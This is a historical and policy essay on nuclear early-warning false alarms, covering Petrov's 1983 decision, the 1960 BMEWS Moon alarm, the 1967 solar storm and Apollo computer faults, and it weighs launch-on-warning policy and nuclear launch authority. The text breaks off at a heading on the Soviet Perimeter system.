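On the night of the alarm, Cosmos 1382 was the satellite on watch, near the highest point of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have pointed at the sun. They suspect there were high clouds over the base. Such clouds lie above most of the atmosphere that normally absorbs reflected sunlight, so much more of the light reflected off them could reach the satellite.

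Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction. But near the equinox, which had fallen three days earlier, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected a far brighter beam towards the detector, like a mirror. As one cloud after another reflected the sunlight, the computer counted one launch, then two, and eventually five.

Forden and colleagues call it a guess that sunlight reflected off clouds caused the alarm. But Petrov described the same cause to TIME, comparing it to a child playing with a vanity mirror whose reflection happened to hit the system's eye. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections from the sun. These explanations are compatible, because the software would have failed to reject the reflected light. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, Petrov said that investigators had found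 the reflection to be rare but predictable. If so, the designers could have allowed for it, just as NORAD's engineers could have designed a line test that did not resemble an attack.

Oko's warning was more believable than the random numbers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in June 1980. Oko reported a plausible type of missile from a real missile base, and the count rose steadily, without the jumps and disappearances that had made the American officers suspicious.

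### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Over the years, Petrov gave interviewers several reasons for doubting the alarm. Such a reason helps only if a real attack would probably have looked different, and some of his reasons meet that condition better than others.

The best-known sign that the alarm was false is that it showed only five missiles. Petrov's briefings had described an American attack as massive, and he expected hundreds. The small number was good evidence, because a false alarm could easily show so few missiles and a real attack rarely would. This reasoning depends on a guess about American plans, however, and even a large attack might begin with a few missiles, although in 1983 the count stopped at five. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators partly because, according to Forden and colleagues, a single missile on its path could have blinded the radars before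 a bigger strike.

Petrov also knew that Oko had gone into service before it was ready. This made any Oko alarm more likely to be false, but it gave him no reason to doubt this alarm more than any other. Most of the failures Podvig lists were satellites that stopped working, which would cause a missed attack more often than a false alarm. The software problems are more relevant, and Petrov had been working on those himself.

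Petrov had more specific evidence from the people watching the satellite images, who saw no missile trail that night. He had seen many American test and space launches on the monitors, where a missile appeared as a bright, funnel-shaped trail that grew longer. The images came from the same satellite as the alarm, but people rather than the M-10 interpreted them, so they could reveal a software error. However, Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check. If so, the observers might have missed real missiles too. According to the BBC, the protocol treated the observers as a support service and required the duty officer to base the decision on the computer's readings.

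Petrov also mentioned that the radars had not confirmed the attack, according to *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He trusted the radars more than the satellites, but a missile from Montana would have come within radar range about 15 minutes after launch, and Libak says Petrov and his crew had only eight to ten minutes to decide. The radars would have detected nothing by then whether or not an attack was under way, so dual phenomenology could not help him.

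This table uses the method from the previous section to weigh these reasons. The chances are only illustrative, and the last column shows how much each observation reduces the odds that the attack is real.

| What Petrov could observe | Chance in a real attack | Chance in a false alarm | Odds of attack divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 25 |
| No trail in the images | 1 in 2 | Almost certain | 2 |
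| No radar detection after 10 minutes | Certain | Certain | 1 |
| No radar detection after 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 100 |

If the first three rows are independent, together they divide the odds of a real attack by 50. Petrov later said he was only 50/50. On these figures, an officer who ended at even odds must have started about 98 per cent sure that the attack was real. Perhaps Petrov trusted the computer a great deal even as he rejected its report, or perhaps "50/50" just meant that he did not know.

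### An alarm that was too certain

The computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest", which according to Chatham House appeared on the console as the figure 3. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and this one had passed them all.

This made Petrov more suspicious, though it would have reassured most officers. He was not sure that a target could pass every check under those circumstances. Chatham House quotes a later comment that the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability" in such conditions. This reason depended most on his technical knowledge, because an officer who knew only what the figure 3 meant could not have known when it should not appear. It is also hard to test, because nobody has published how the checks worked. If they all examined data from one satellite, passing 28 of them was much weaker evidence than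 28 separate observations would have been.

Chatham House also states that Petrov looked at readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position. If the readings did match, a fault in the shared software might explain why.

Libak mentions another technical clue. Just before midnight, Petrov reportedly noticed on a monitor that the line between day and night divided the United States in two, and he later thought the sudden change in light might have confused the satellite's calculations. This explanation is close to the real cause, but the line could not have been there yet, because midnight in Moscow is afternoon across the continental United States. Petrov gave this account two decades later, when he had known for years that sunlight was to blame, and that knowledge may have influenced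 his memory.

Petrov's technical knowledge made him aware that the computer could be wrong, suspicious of its certainty, and willing to give weight to evidence that was secondary under the protocol, but he did not identify the fault that night. His strongest reason for doubt was the small number of missiles, which any officer with the same briefings could have noticed without knowing anything about software. Even so, Petrov believed that a colleague on shift in his place would have raised the alarm.

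Dismissing the alarm also made sense even if it was as likely to be real as false. According to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), the Soviet military was apparently confident that enough of its forces would survive a small attack to retaliate. Many people would die if Petrov dismissed five real missiles, but the country could still retaliate. Confirming a false alarm would leave its leaders deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack that did not exist, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and Moscow feared that a coming NATO exercise was a cover for an invasion.

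### Whether the decision prevented a war

The BBC reports that Petrov telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Yet in the same article it says that he decided not to report the launches, and that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate. That is closer to the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors.

The warning had probably reached Petrov's superiors already. In Libak's account, the duty officer at the next command post received it automatically. When an agitated Petrov rang, the person who answered said they could see the alarm too and told him to do his job. Russia Matters reports that the alerts also went automatically to the General Staff, the high command of the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues say only that this was possible, because the General Staff seem to have been calling Petrov for more information.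 In either case, Petrov had to judge whether a warning that others could see was real.

Podvig argues that several more things would have had to go wrong before a launch. At least three higher levels would have assessed the alarm: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could have decided to act, and because the Soviet plan was to absorb an attack first, it would have issued at most the preliminary command. Podvig thinks nobody would have launched missiles before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

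In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system had gaps in its radar network, and its satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines at sea. Podvig writes that the system's main purpose was to detect a massive attack. Soviet planners also expected a crisis to give them hours or days to ready their forces, so they had less need to fire at the first warning.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, reached a similar conclusion. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, he said that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from the radars. Waiting for radar confirmation is a weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions, but it would have been enough in September 1983 because the radars would have detected nothing. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations went further and argued that one person could not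 start or prevent a nuclear war, a claim it had an obvious interest in making.

Blair disagreed. In an interview quoted in *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov, he said that the whole Soviet system in 1983 was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly". He cited the Korean airliner as evidence of how nervous and prone to error that system had become.

The attack on the airliner is good evidence of the mood but less good evidence of what would have followed a satellite alarm, because a fighter pilot can fire on the orders of air-defence commanders, whereas a nuclear launch needed the country's leaders. Podvig has the better case on what the Soviet forces were built and organised to do. Nobody can know what the leaders would have done, as Podvig acknowledges, and standard procedure is a less reliable guide when leaders are frightened.

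The extra layers were also less of a safeguard than their number suggests. Until the radars could detect missiles, every command centre above Petrov relied on the same satellites and program, whose output it was his job to interpret. If he had confirmed the attack, the others would have had little evidence to contradict him, and Petrov himself thought that nobody would have objected.

A confirmed alarm would most likely have raised the forces' state of readiness. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that in a surprise attack, the satellites' "missile attack" signal would activate a communications system linking the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and help to move the forces from routine duty to combat mode. Chatham House likewise credits Petrov with heading off a possible preliminary command. On this reading, he spared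 the leadership several very dangerous minutes, a considerable achievement even if the alarm would not have led to a launch.

### What happened to Petrov and the designers

Petrov recalled that General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence forces, initially congratulated him, and Libak reports that a commander promised to recommend him for a medal. The Associated Press reported instead that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. In all accounts, he received no medal.

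Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov ordered an investigation, and the commission reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep the log during the alarm. According to the Sun Journal, the log was blank because he had an intercom to his staff in one hand and a telephone to his superiors in the other. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. To reward him, they would have had to admit that the system had failed, and, as he told an interviewer in 2004, "someone would have had to take the rap". He meant above all the system's developers, who included eminent scientists with enormous budgets.

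There is little sign that the designers suffered much. Podvig cites a semi-official Russian history in which the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the chief designer, though that history dates the alarm to July. According to the Sun Journal, the investigators found many other technical faults and blamed computer assembly technicians in Moldova, and the assembly work moved to Ukraine. Bad assembly might explain some of those faults, but not why the program mistook sunlight for a rocket.

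The engineers fixed the problem. They rewrote the software to filter out reflections, and in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. Because Oko sent its raw data to the ground, the engineers could also build a detailed record of clouds, sunlight and other natural backgrounds. Forden and colleagues consider this a big advantage in designing later systems.

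Votintsev revealed the incident to the public in the early 1990s. Accounts of Petrov's departure from the service differ. He told the Knight Ridder interviewer that his superiors had not persecuted him and that he kept working shifts, although he received no further promotion. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that his superiors reassigned him and that he retired early. Libak writes that Petrov left in 1984 because his wife was ill. He then worked for a couple of years at Kometa, the institute that had developed Oko.

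## Reaching specialists and designers while the alarm is still running

Petrov had a software engineer's knowledge, and he was at the console because he happened to be covering a friend's shift. Most duty officers work with a machine that other people built. If they need to know something about it that their training didn't cover, they have only minutes to get the answer from someone who is not on watch.

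People outside the crew on duty reportedly helped during two false alarms of the American warning system, in 1960 and 1967, and during two Apollo Moon landings. The landings involved no weapons, but the problem was similar. The astronauts could not interpret what their computer was reporting, and the people who understood it were on Earth.

### The Moon over Thule

The first BMEWS radar site, at Thule in Greenland, began limited operations at the start of October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, the site's radars swept two flat fans across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would pass through both, and a computer would estimate its path and point of impact. On 5 October something entered the lower fan, and NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

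The radar had detected the rising Moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, but an echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's range would return in about three hundredths of a second. By the time the Moon's echo arrived, the radar had sent many more pulses. It matched the echo to a recent one, which made the Moon appear to be an object a few thousand kilometres away.

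NORAD's officers did not need to know this to dismiss the alarm. Ray writes that they treated it as false because the computer had predicted no points of impact. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (1975), a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that SAC did the same. It says investigators identified the Moon as the cause only afterwards.

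The alarm also developed too slowly for a missile attack. Ray reports that the object took 20 minutes to reach the upper fan, while a missile rising at several kilometres a second would cover the gap in a minute or two. Nobody could have waited the full 20 minutes, since BMEWS was expected to give only 15 minutes' warning, but an officer who knew the radar well could have become suspicious after three or four minutes.

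Thule also lacked tracking radars, which were meant partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had planned to install three but opened the site with none because of spending limits. RCA, the main contractor, began building one that October and finished it the following July.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a 1962 profile of RCA's former project head, Brainerd Holmes, says that a designer identified the source of the signals. In this version, bombers stood ready on the runways while someone phoned Holmes at home in Moorestown, New Jersey, and got him out of bed. He listened to a description of the signals and realised that the pulses must have bounced off the Moon.

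The call may well have happened. RCA had 700 people running and supporting the Thule site, so Holmes, its project head, was an obvious person to call. But the story comes from an admiring profile written two years later, when he was in charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight, and it gives no time for the call or the answer. Neither official history mentions the call. If investigators found the cause only afterwards, Holmes may have explained an alarm that NORAD had already rejected.

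Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (2000), credit an Air Force captain at the Thule radar with finding the cause of the alarms. Their article appeared in the journal of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design BMEWS. In their account, the command centre had to confirm the warning with the site by telephone before anyone could alert the president or the bombers. The captain thought the radar was malfunctioning and asked for time to check it. The captain then switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and concluded that they came from the Moon.

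This was a good test of whether the radar had a fault. False signals from inside the receiver or the computer would have continued with the transmitter off, so the signals stopped because the pulses had been hitting something. But echoes from real missiles would have stopped too. To tell the Moon from a missile, the captain would have had to notice that the echoes took more than two seconds to stop, and Stone and Banner do not mention this delay. They also date the alarm to 6 September, before the site was operating, although they place it in the operating phase that began that autumn.

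The best-known explanation is that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York, and an attack while he was there seemed inconceivable. This explanation was in print by the following year, in a pair of articles about fallout shelters by Hagan and Adams (1961) in the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó. Hagan, a teaching fellow at Harvard, wrote that Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian officer in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York.

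Khrushchev's whereabouts would have been excellent evidence, because they did not depend on any radar or computer and could be checked without technical knowledge. But Hagan gave no source for the exchange, and he used it to argue that shelters make war more likely, since a leader in a shelter would have made the attack more believable. He also called it only one reason for the decision, so it does not contradict the official account. Slemon could have both asked about Khrushchev and noticed the missing impact points.

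The more dramatic details are less reliable. The newspaper report *4-Minute Nightmare* says the radar reported a single missile, while Time's review of a television re-creation says more than a hundred. *BMEWS* (1996), a memoir by McManus, a technician who later worked at Thule, mentions thousands of warnings and says NORAD shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. But according to Ray, NORAD's operations centre was still in a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base in 1960. McManus was then working at an aircraft factory in Ohio and did not see RCA's job advertisement until the next January.

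The two official histories are the best evidence, although the later one may have drawn on the same records as the earlier. They agree that the Moon caused the alarm and that NORAD rejected it because no impact points appeared. The captain's test and the call to Holmes are plausible, but each comes from a single later account. Slemon's question has an early source but no named witness.

It is also unclear who fixed the problem. Stone and Banner credit a member of a Lincoln Laboratory team that went to Thule in December, after RCA had proposed a remedy that would remove most of the false echoes but not all. His fix was to change the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would be tuned to another frequency when an echo returned from the Moon. McManus credits RCA's engineers with a device called the "Moon Gater", which worked in much the same way, and Time credits Holmes.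 Each account favours the writer's own employer or the subject of the article.

Wright (2015) says in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody designing the system had considered that the Moon could cause false alarms, and that the problem came to light only once the system was in use. This is the most important point for a duty officer who hopes to ring an expert, because it means Holmes could not have looked the answer up. The Air Force's 1957 requirements told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of them does not mention the Moon. If *Time* is right, Holmes worked out the answer from what he knew about how far the pulses would travel, and another designer might have taken hours to think of it.

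### Solar forecasters inside NORAD

By 1967 NORAD had one kind of specialist at its headquarters. On 23 May that year, what looked like Soviet jamming disrupted the radars at all three BMEWS sites. According to *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016), commanders viewed full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war, and the Air Force got more aircraft ready to take off.

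The interference came from the Sun, which had just produced one of the strongest radio bursts on record. Observers measured the highest intensity at 606 megahertz. Nobody was measuring at 440 megahertz, the frequency BMEWS used, but Knipp and colleagues are virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong there too. The Sun was low in the sky and in view of all three sites, and some of the antennas pointed straight at it.

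Radar operators had mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming as early as the Second World War, so the Air Force knew of the danger. In the early 1960s its weather service sent a few officers to study for advanced degrees in solar physics and related fields, and set up a network of solar observers to support NORAD's radars. Its solar forecast centre opened in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. The centre soon moved into Cheyenne Mountain to be near the people making decisions, and began working around the clock.

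Arnold Snyder was one of the forecasters on duty, and his recollections appear in the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016). A colleague who forecast ordinary weather asked him, on behalf of NORAD's command post, whether there was any activity on the Sun. Snyder remembers replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then giving the details more calmly.

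Two observations supported the solar explanation. All the affected radars were in sunlight, and the interference faded as the Sun's radio emission faded. The second was stronger evidence, because a Soviet jammer would have had no reason to follow the Sun's output. However, the forecasters could not get it until the burst weakened.

Observatories measured the burst in detail, but the evidence for what happened inside NORAD is much thinner. Knipp and colleagues rely on the memories of retired officers, some of whom are co-authors, on a 1995 talk, and on online tributes to the forecasters' commander, Colonel C. K. Anderson, who died in 2015. According to the tributes, the forecasters' information eventually allowed the aircraft to stand down. The sources do not record when the command post asked its question or when the answer reached SAC.

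The 1995 talk, which drew on Air Force documents from the early 1980s, is less flattering than the tributes. It confirms that the forecasters notified NORAD in real time, but adds that outside agencies "were not aware of the space environmental factors" and made uninformed decisions. Perhaps NORAD had the explanation while SAC was still getting bombers ready. Earth Magazine's *May 23, 1967* reports that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, but that there are no detailed accounts of what each base did.

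Knipp and colleagues also argue that once the bombers were in the air, the solar storm might have prevented anyone from recalling them, because crews had orders to complete the mission unless clearly called back. This does not fit well with the account by Wainstein and colleagues, who describe bombers taking off under "positive control", without a commitment to strike. If crews needed a further order to attack, a radio blackout would have kept them from attacking. A mass take-off could still have alarmed the Soviet Union, so the forecasters' work was valuable even if their answer did not prevent a war.

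The forecasters had several advantages over Holmes. They were awake, in the same complex as the command post, and already watching the Sun, which had caused the trouble. They had also been briefing NORAD regularly, so the command post's staff knew they could ask them. But the forecasters could help only with problems caused by the Sun, and could not have diagnosed a faulty chip. In 1973 the centre moved to SAC's base in Nebraska, where it could use more powerful computers.

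### Apollo 11 and the handwritten list

In July 1969 NASA needed an answer much faster. Apollo 11's lander was about ten kilometres above the Moon when its guidance computer raised an alarm with the number 1202. Neil Armstrong asked mission control what it meant. Mission control told the astronauts to continue less than half a minute after they first reported the alarm.

The answer came quickly because of a mistake in a practice session about two weeks before. The instructors set off a similar alarm in a simulated landing, and the guidance officer, Steve Bales, called the landing off. At the debriefing he learned that this was wrong, because the computer was still doing everything the landing required. Flight director Gene Kranz then told the team to work out a response to every possible program alarm. Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported Bales from a back room, wrote the responses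 out by hand and kept the list on his desk.

When the 1202 alarm appeared, Garman told Bales that it was harmless as long as it did not recur too often and everything else looked normal. Four more alarms followed during the descent. One had a different number, but Garman recognised it as the same type.

The alarm meant the computer had run out of room for new tasks. Programmers at MIT had designed it to restart when this happened, drop the less important work, and carry on steering. False signals from a radar that the landing did not need were using up the computer's time. Nobody in Houston knew this until engineers found the cause after the landing, while the astronauts were on the surface.

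Garman could give the right answer without knowing what had gone wrong because his list sorted the alarms by what the computer could still do. The same approach would suit missile warning, where no list of causes could be complete. In October 1960, an entry such as "highest alarm, no predicted impacts: treat as false" would have been enough, even though nobody had thought of the Moon as a possible cause. In June 1980, the useful entry would have covered missiles that appeared on a display but that no sensor had detected.

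But a mistake on a missile-warning list might lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Garman's team could find gaps in its knowledge by simulating a landing, because it knew what a normal landing looked like. Nobody has seen a real nuclear missile attack, so the people who write the entries have to imagine what one would look like on the screens.

### Apollo 14 and the faulty switch

The list would not have helped with a fault on Apollo 14 that nobody had planned for and that would have stopped the landing. On 5 February 1971, while the lander was orbiting the Moon, controllers in Houston saw that its computer was receiving a signal from the abort button, which nobody had pressed. The signal disappeared when an astronaut tapped the panel, which suggested a loose piece of metal inside the switch.

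The signal did no harm while the lander was in orbit, but once the descent had begun, the computer would have responded by abandoning the landing and sending the lander back up. Engineers could not transmit a corrected program, because the program was physically wired into the computer's memory.

Don Eyles, who had written part of the landing software at MIT, found a workaround. The routine that checked the abort button ignored it if an abort program already seemed to be running. The crew could type new values into a few memory locations to make the computer treat an abort as already under way, then restore its normal guidance after the engine had started. Engineers tried the procedure in a simulator, Houston read it out to the crew, and Edgar Mitchell entered the first part minutes before the descent.

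The job took a few hours at most, and it depended on knowledge that only someone familiar with the code was likely to have. Disabling the routine also meant that the abort button no longer worked on the main computer, so in a real emergency the crew would have had to start an abort another way. Eyles and his colleagues had time to consider that risk because the switch had failed before the descent. If it had failed a few minutes into the descent, the fault would have ended the landing before anyone could telephone MIT.

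### Response times and the time budget

The four arrangements suit very different points in Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack.

| Arrangement | Case | Time to a useful answer | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers prepared in advance | Apollo 11 | Less than 30 seconds | The duty officers' three minutes |
| Specialists on shift in the same complex | Solar storm, 1967 | Not recorded, probably minutes | The president's seven minutes, perhaps the duty officers' three |
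| Telephone call to a designer at home | Moon alarm, 1960, if Time is right | Not recorded | The president's seven minutes, if the call starts early |
| Designer working with the code and a simulator | Apollo 14 | A few hours | Only after the deadline |

Getting an answer from someone at home in time is difficult but possible. Blair allows up to five minutes to find the president, whose staff plan for this. Suppose finding an engineer also takes five minutes, and describing the problem and thinking about it takes another three. If the duty officer calls when the warning first appears, at minute 1, the answer arrives at minute 9, just as the president's briefing begins. If the officer first spends three minutes judging the warning, the answer arrives at minute 12, five minutes before the president has to decide.

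The call would therefore have to go out before anybody knew whether the alarm was serious. The burden would be modest, because at the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, an engineer on call would be called about once every five days. The call would be useless for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, because an answer at minute 9 would come after the deadline for launching the silo missiles.

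Knowing whom to call is harder. In 1960 one company had managed the whole radar project, and its head understood the physics. By 1980 tracing a single bad chip took several companies and laboratories. A duty officer cannot work out which of them to call while the alarm is running, so a single engineer on call would need to know the whole system well enough to say which part not to trust.

The arrangements work best together. A prepared list can cover known failures and unknown ones that have recognisable consequences. A specialist on shift can then examine whatever the list does not cover. The specialist needs an open line to the sensor sites, because staff there may know things that nobody at headquarters could. Soon after the Moon alarm, for example, BMEWS began reporting false threats whenever vehicles drove near the radar antennas. Designers who need to examine the code cannot help within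 30 minutes, however quickly someone reaches them.

### Gaining time by giving up launch on warning

In 1960 there was more time, because most of the American nuclear force consisted of bombers. Wainstein and colleagues point out that bombers could take off on an uncertain warning and come back. According to *4-Minute Nightmare*, the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check an alarm before sending the crews a final order to attack. If Holmes did get his call, he could have thought for an hour and still answered in time.

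Missiles took those hours away because nobody can recall them after launch. Planners in the early 1960s had expected Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles in submarines to depend less on warning than bombers did, because they thought the missiles could survive an attack. But according to the National Security Archive, successive administrations have kept launch on warning, despite frequent criticism from insiders over the risk of an accidental launch.

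If the United States gave up launch on warning, as William Perry and Tom Collina propose, specialists would have hours to investigate an alarm, though they would hardly need them to recognize most false alarms. If the warning system reports missiles from Russia and nothing has exploded after about 30 minutes, there were no missiles, and the designers can look for the fault with nobody waiting to launch.

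To wait, leaders need reliable reports of whether anything has exploded. In the 1960s the United States had a separate network, the Bomb Alarm System, that used optical sensors to detect and locate nuclear explosions. Such a network provides evidence that does not come from the missile-warning computers, but its own faults could do great harm if leaders relied on it alone.

Specialists would matter more after a single explosion of unknown origin, a case Hagan worried about in 1961, along with accidental launches. Experts might need hours or days to determine whose weapon it was and whether anyone had meant to fire it, so a president committed to a fast response would not have their answer in time.

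The main objection is that an attack might destroy the missiles in their silos before the president could use them. The United States has about 400 of these. Firing them on warning makes sense only if

chance the attack is real × harm avoided by firing early > chance it is false × harm of starting a nuclear war

In the illustrative figures used earlier for the June 1980 alarms, the chance of a real attack in a calm year is about 1 in 790, even when two independent sensors agree. To justify firing early, the harm avoided would have to be almost 790 times as great as the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, the same evidence would mean a 3 in 4 chance of a real attack, and the harm avoided would still have to be a third as great as that of a mistaken war.

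Even a third is a demanding standard. Firing early does not stop warheads already on their way, and submarines at sea can retaliate whether or not the silos survive. Missiles fired early might destroy some weapons that Russia had held back, which could save many lives, but this would require good information about what was left to hit. Wainstein and colleagues report that in exercises with the warning systems of the 1960s, leaders had to decide on retaliation with no real knowledge of the nature of the attack. Satellites have improved the information available, but leaders who wait will generally still know more about who attacked and what they hit.

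Supporters of launch on warning can accept all of this and still argue that the policy helps deter an attack. If Russian leaders believe that the silos may be empty when their warheads arrive, they have less reason to aim at them. A known promise to wait would remove that doubt. How much the promise would weaken deterrence depends on whether any Russian leader would attack the silos while American submarines could still destroy Russia's cities. If the submarines are secure, the effect is small. If Russia learned to find them, the silos would matter much more and waiting would be riskier.

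The proposal also comes in two forms. Wright wants the United States to take its missiles off alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes. This would protect against a frightened president as well as a faulty computer, but it would expose the country to the race back to alert that Greg Weaver described. A president could instead leave the missiles ready and decide not to fire them on warning. That avoids the race and requires neither new equipment nor an agreement with Russia. But the president could abandon the decision during an alarm, as the head of STRATCOM described incoming missiles and the time left to launch. A specialist who needed an hour would then again have only seven minutes.

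## Who has the authority to stop a launch, and what happens if nobody answers

Even when an engineer is right about a fault and reaches the duty officer in time, someone with authority has to accept the engineer's judgment and act on it to stop the launch.

In 1980 Hart and Goldwater considered which command should have that authority. They found that three Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, while a fourth developed new equipment. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the sensors, a communications command ran the electronics, and the American part of NORAD kept only its command post and the job of interpreting the data. The senators wanted one commander to manage all of it, and SAC was an obvious candidate.

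But SAC also held the bombers and missiles. If it took over the whole warning system, the same command would decide whether an attack was under way and how to respond. The senators asked a number of people about this, and none disagreed that the two jobs should stay separate. Both would have to be done under "incredible tension and pressure", and they involve different considerations. The senators admitted there had been "little or no formal study" of the question, but they still recommended keeping the jobs separate.

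The alarms of June 1980 fit the intuition that judging a warning and responding to it should be separate jobs. SAC had reason to start its bombers' engines early to protect the aircraft, while NORAD's main task was to say whether missiles were coming. An officer doing both jobs might let the danger of waiting influence how they judged the evidence.

In the Soviet Union, too, the early-warning army, which assessed warnings, was separate from the Strategic Rocket Forces, which had the land-based missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a false alarm on 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling anyone higher up. Every command centre above the site received an alarm of a missile attack from China. The early-warning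 army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

In the United States the separation breaks down near the top, because the head of STRATCOM, SAC's successor, would both tell the president about an attack and carry out the response.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone from handling a nuclear weapon or its launch codes alone. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile crew, both officers must act before the crew's launch command counts.

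Requiring a second person makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose that 1 officer in 1,000 would turn a key without an order, and that 1 in 100 would fail to turn it when ordered. If their errors are independent, a crew of two has a 1 in a million chance of launching without an order and about a 1 in 50 chance of failing to carry out a real one.

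American silo squadrons make up for this by having five crews, any two of which can fire all 50 missiles. With the same figures, the chance that too few crews obey a real order is less than 1 in a million, and the chance that two crews launch without an order is about 1 in 100 billion.

It does much less against an order that is authentic but mistaken, because the crews can check the codes but not the warning. Even if each crew had a 50% chance of refusing, the launch would go ahead about 80% of the time. Training makes refusal even less likely. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled a night during the Watergate scandal when the Pentagon ordered his crew to prepare to fire. They took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. Hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to expect the launch order next.

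According to Podvig, a technical fault in the mid-1970s sent the Soviet Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. About 30 command centres received it, and only one obeyed. Officers at the other centres recognised it as an error and ignored the standard procedure. This was an order to raise readiness, and they might have treated a launch order differently. The override was impressive, but it might have worried a commander who needed real orders obeyed.

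### Advising a president who decides alone

The two-person rule does not apply to the American president. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017 (published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019), the chairman, Bob Corker, pointed out that the president's sole authority applies whether or not the country is under attack. The committee's top Democrat, Ben Cardin, said he could not assure voters that the system would prevent an impulsive decision.

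General Robert Kehler, who ran STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013, was more reassuring. He told the committee about a process of assessment, review and consultation, and said the military "does not blindly follow orders". An order must be legal, which means it must meet the tests of military necessity, distinction between military and civilian targets, and proportionality. Kehler said applying those tests had been part of his job.

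Legal review is a real check on a president who wants to start a war for no good reason, but it offers little protection against a false alarm. Officers who believed an attack was real would probably consider an order to retaliate lawful. An expert who thinks the warning is wrong is disputing the facts, and the president is free to ignore anyone's advice about the facts.

The Soviet system gave some advisers more power. In peacetime, Podvig writes, the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent the preliminary command. The duty officer at the General Staff would first set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". Podvig thinks the general secretary almost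 certainly could not order a launch alone.

It is less clear whether Russia's president can launch nuclear weapons alone. Chatham House notes that Russian law gives the president ultimate authority, but that scholars disagree about whether one nuclear suitcase is enough to authorize a launch. It also quotes Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Rocket Forces, who wrote in 2003 that a launch was impossible without the military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts.

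If a launch needs a second person's agreement, as it did in the Soviet Union, a defence minister who believes an engineer's objection can stop the launch by refusing. An American defence secretary can only try to persuade the president, who doesn't need the secretary's agreement. But the Soviet arrangement also required several people to be alive, reachable and in agreement before a launch, and a surprise attack might have left none of them alive or reachable.

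### When nobody answers

If nobody answers, a system that needs a person's consent to launch does nothing, which engineers call failing safe. A system that launches unless someone vetoes it is fail-deadly, because it attacks when a broken communications link or the commander's death prevents a veto.

If a launch requires someone's consent, an enemy has a reason to kill whoever can give it. Blair (2014), in a review of Eric Schlosser's work, describes declassified American studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents responded by giving senior and mid-ranking commanders authority to launch under certain conditions. The United States also kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock for three decades, with a crew who could send the launch order if the command posts on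 the ground were destroyed.

This arrangement still requires consent, but from someone lower in the chain of command. It makes an attack on the leadership less useful, but it also increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. Soviet leaders disliked giving generals that much independence. According to Blair, they instead dug deep bunkers and built a system to automate retaliation.

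### How Perimeter worked

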